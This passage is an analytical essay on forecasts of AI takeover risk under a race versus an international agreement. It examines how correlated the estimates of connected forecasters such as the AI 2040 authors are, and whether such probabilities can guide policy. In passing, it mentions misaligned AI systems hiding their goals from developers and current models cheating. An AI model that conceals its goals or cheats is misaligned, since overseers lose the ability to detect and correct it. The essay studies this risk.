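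Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover under *AI 2040*'s version of Plan C at about 20%, and Larsen puts it at about 70%. They wrote the roadmap for that plan together, so the 50-point difference can hardly come from the roadmap. They may disagree about inputs that it leaves open, such as how often AI systems would secretly work against their developers, but each would still have to use their own judgement to estimate those inputs.

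Kokotajlo bases his view that a race is so dangerous on the "safety tax" that alignment may carry. He told 80,000 Hours that this tax could be in money, computing power or time, much as seat belts and airbags add to the price of a car. He thinks developers going at the maximum possible speed, and so accepting no tax, probably cannot build an aligned superintelligence. Under Plan A, the world's computing capacity keeps growing, so if a safe design needed ten times as much computation, developers could run it after waiting a year or two. If researchers found that the tax was close to zero, Kokotajlo's 90% ought to fall a long way. His risk figures depend on how likely he thinks each size of tax is, but he has not given those probabilities.

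Most of the figures in the table probably depend largely on beliefs about how hard alignment is. Kokotajlo's estimates would follow if he gave a 10% chance that alignment is easy enough to solve in a race, a 60–71% chance that it needs the extra time an agreement would provide, and a 19–30% chance that even an agreement wouldn't be enough. For Greenblatt, the corresponding chances would be 55%, 15–26% and 19–30%. These divisions are reconstructions, but they suggest that the two differ over how likely alignment is to be solvable in a race. There is so little evidence on that question that almost any answer is possible. Holden Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* treats it as plausible that the problem is trivial for AI of roughly human ability, and also plausible that it is "fiendishly hard". Another commenter on *AI 2040* suspected that a disagreement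 with Kokotajlo came from different views of alignment's difficulty, and thought people might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon.

Breaking a risk into components doesn't necessarily produce an independent estimate. *The Economics of p(doom)* expresses the probability of doom in terms of four others, and its scenarios assign them values that the paper calls "rough numerical guesses". These values were chosen to be consistent with the totals that well-known experts had already given, so the results can't confirm those experts' estimates.

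### Separate evidence and separate people

Nobody has observed superintelligence being reached, either in a race or under a treaty, so forecasters rely on indirect evidence. They share much of that evidence, such as cheating by current models, the attack on Hugging Face and the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises. Christiano's and niplav's pairs of estimates at least predate the attack, so they can't be reactions to it.

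Kokotajlo warned that misaligned systems may hide their goals, so better evidence may not arrive in time. Forecasters would expect a period without visible failures whether alignment was going well or failing secretly.

*AGI catastrophe and takeover* starts instead from how often disaster occurred in each of several classes of past events that an AI catastrophe could plausibly resemble. The exercise made its author think extinction less likely but AI more important. The author's final probabilities were still higher than the historical comparisons suggested. These comparisons come from outside the usual arguments about alignment, but they don't distinguish the risk under a race from the risk under an agreement.

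The people whose estimates appear in the table are also closely connected. Five of the nine rows come from people who co-wrote *AI 2040* or from the AI Futures Project. Greenblatt co-wrote *AI 2040*, so his 2025 estimates and the project's 2026 estimates cannot count as independent support for the same conclusion.

Some of the scenario's reviewers had also helped make it. Scott Alexander, who introduced it on Astral Codex Ten, co-wrote *AI 2027* and wrote some of *AI 2040*. He has also recommended grants to organisations developing the verification technology that Plan A needs. He disclosed all of this in his post. A staff member at Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, said in a comment on the announcement that they had worked on the scenario for many months and some colleagues for even longer. Christiano published his 2023 estimates on LessWrong, and Greenblatt published his five plans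 on its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum.

There are also older links between these sources. Karnofsky wrote in his *Playbook* that he was relying heavily on conversations with Christiano and Carl Shulman, and Shulman co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*. Karnofsky's very wide range, Christiano's pair of estimates and the best-known model of an AI race thus come from people who have influenced one another, directly or through someone else.

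Such links don't prove that anyone copied a number. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo worked on the same scenario, and their estimates for a race still differ by 45 points. The Lightcone employee praised *AI 2040* highly but said it wasn't the best plan they had seen. The links matter most where the group agrees, because the agreement could come from a shared mistake.

### How much agreement among connected people is worth

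Suppose that n people estimate the same quantity, that their errors are typically the same size, and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. Averaging the estimates cancels the mistakes that differ from person to person but leaves the shared mistakes in place. The average is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*AI 2040* has six authors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.7, their estimates would together carry as much information as 6/(1 + 5 × 0.7), or about 1.3, independent forecasts. The figure would be 2.4 at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.1 at 0.9. These correlations are illustrative, because the real one can't be measured while the true answer is unknown.

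Adding more members to such a group hardly helps. If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.7, a group of any size is equivalent to fewer than 1/0.7, or about 1.4, independent forecasters. A seventh co-author would add about 0.01 to that number, while an equally accurate forecaster who had never read the group's work, and whose errors were unrelated to theirs, would add 1.

The spread of the estimates doesn't measure shared error, because shared error moves all the estimates together. Suppose the six authors' figures for Plan A had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If their errors were independent, the average would have a standard error of 4/√6, or about 1.6 points. If their errors had a correlation of 0.7, the spread would reflect only 30% of the variance in each person's error. The typical individual error would then be 4/√0.3, or 7.3 points, and the standard error of the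 average would be about 6.3 points, almost four times the figure for independent errors.

The authors' estimates for an agreement all lie within 11 points of one another, while those for a race are up to 45 points apart. The authors designed Plan A together and discussed for months how it might succeed or fail. Their estimates for an agreement would be just as close if they had all overlooked the same weakness, so the narrower range doesn't necessarily mean those estimates are more reliable.

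Estimates can be correlated for good reasons. Physicists who know the same theory make similar predictions and are usually right. If the main arguments about misalignment are sound, people who have studied them should also reach similar estimates. The formula doesn't show whether those estimates are right, but it does imply that they are likely to be right or wrong together, so the number of people who agree adds little evidence.

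### Two camps, and only one in the table

Severin Field tried to find out why estimates range from 99%, given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to LeCun's figure of effectively zero. His 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the AI experts who knew least about the main ideas in AI safety were the least concerned about a catastrophe. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, Field's respondents fell into two camps: those who see AI as a tool that people can control and give a low p(doom), and those who see it as an agent that people can't control and give a high one.

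Members of a camp presumably share many of their errors as well as their conclusions. If a survey had 100 experts, 50 in each camp, and their errors had a correlation of 0.7 within a camp and none between camps, each camp would provide as much information as 1.4 independent experts, and the whole survey as much as 2.8. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a large sample can contain very few independent opinions. Averaging the camps would also give a figure that hardly anyone in either camp believed.

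As with AI Impacts' survey, it is unclear whether reading about the risks made people worry or the worry came first. If the worry came first, familiarity with the arguments is a poor reason to give someone's estimate more weight. An experiment could settle this by giving the arguments to a random half of a group and then comparing the two halves' estimates.

Almost everyone in the table seems to see AI as an uncontrollable agent. The lowest estimate for the riskier case in any pair is 45%. Someone who expected people to keep control of AI, as they do of other tools, might put the risk at 1% in a race and 0.5% under an agreement, but nobody with such views has contributed a pair of estimates.

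People also have little reason to give two numbers if they think a race makes no difference. Someone who puts the risk at 20% either way will just say 20%. The table therefore probably exaggerates the effect a typical expert would expect, even if every estimate in it is honest and careful.

### Whether the numbers are too unreliable for policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of existential catastrophe from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of many similar houses, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact because they understand how asteroids move. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no closely similar past cases and no tested theory, so they have to rely on personal judgement.

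Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a good forecasting record solves this. Skill at predicting elections or wars may not carry over to events that have never happened, and accuracy on rare events is very hard to check. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of many unrelated disasters whose true probability is 0.1%. About 300 of these questions would have to resolve without a single disaster to show, at the usual 5% significance level, that 1% was too high. No forecaster has a record like that for catastrophes on the scale of an AI takeover.

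They also object on democratic grounds. A government that restricts what people may build owes them reasons they could reasonably accept, and someone else's intuition expressed as a percentage isn't such a reason.

Writers who take the danger seriously accept part of this criticism. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers from AI, acknowledges that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom) and that each figure depends on its author's views about timelines, alignment difficulty, governance and how AI could fail.

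One reply is that governments can't avoid judging the risk. A president who refuses to negotiate with China and one who seeks a deal are both acting on a belief about how dangerous a race is. Stating that belief as a number at least lets other people challenge it. The criticism also applies to low estimates, so it doesn't support the claim that the risk is negligible and no action is needed.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend choosing policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of risk levels, even if the risk turned out to be very small. This works well for measures that impose little burden, such as protecting whistleblowers or requiring companies to report serious incidents. It helps much less with a halt lasting decades, which would deprive people of large benefits and makes sense only if the risk is substantial. To decide on a measure like that, a government needs at least a rough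 idea of the probability.

A rough idea of the fall in risk may still be enough. Suppose a government decides that an agreement is worth making if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by at least 2 percentage points. Every pair of estimates in the table shows a larger fall, so the government would need to know only whether the true fall could be below 2 points, not which pair is closest to the truth. The table is a poor guide to that because it leaves out the people most likely to think the fall is that small.

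Another reply is that the ratio between two estimates may be more accurate than either estimate. Someone who worries too much about AI will probably overestimate the risk both with and without a race, and part of the error will cancel in the ratio. Suppose the true risks are 10% in a race and 3% under an agreement, and a nervous forecaster multiplies the odds by five in both cases. She will estimate 36% and 13%. Both estimates are far too high, and she overstates the fall as 22 percentage points instead of 7, but her odds ratio of 3.6 is correct.

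The cancellation works only if the errors in the two estimates are similar enough. If the errors in the two log-odds are equally large and have a correlation of r, the error in the log of the odds ratio has 2(1 − r) times the variance of the error in either estimate. The odds ratio is therefore more accurate than the separate estimates only if r is above 0.5. The correlation could easily be low if a forecaster compares a realistic race, full of mistakes and bad luck, with an agreement that governments carry out unusually well. Ngo makes this complaint about *AI 2040*. Errors of this kind make the gap look too large instead of cancelling.

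*AI 2040* allows a small test of whether the odds ratio is a sounder quantity than the level of risk, although the test measures only how much its authors agree and not how accurate they are. If the ratio were sounder, people who disagree about the level of risk should agree more closely about the ratio. The highest estimate of the odds of takeover in a race is 11 times the lowest, while the highest under an agreement (Plan A) is only 1.8 times the lowest. Kokotajlo's odds ratio is between 6 and 20 times Greenblatt's, depending on where in the range their figures for Plan A lie. The authors therefore agree no better about how much Plan A would reduce the risk than about the danger of a race, and much less well than about the risk that would remain under Plan A.
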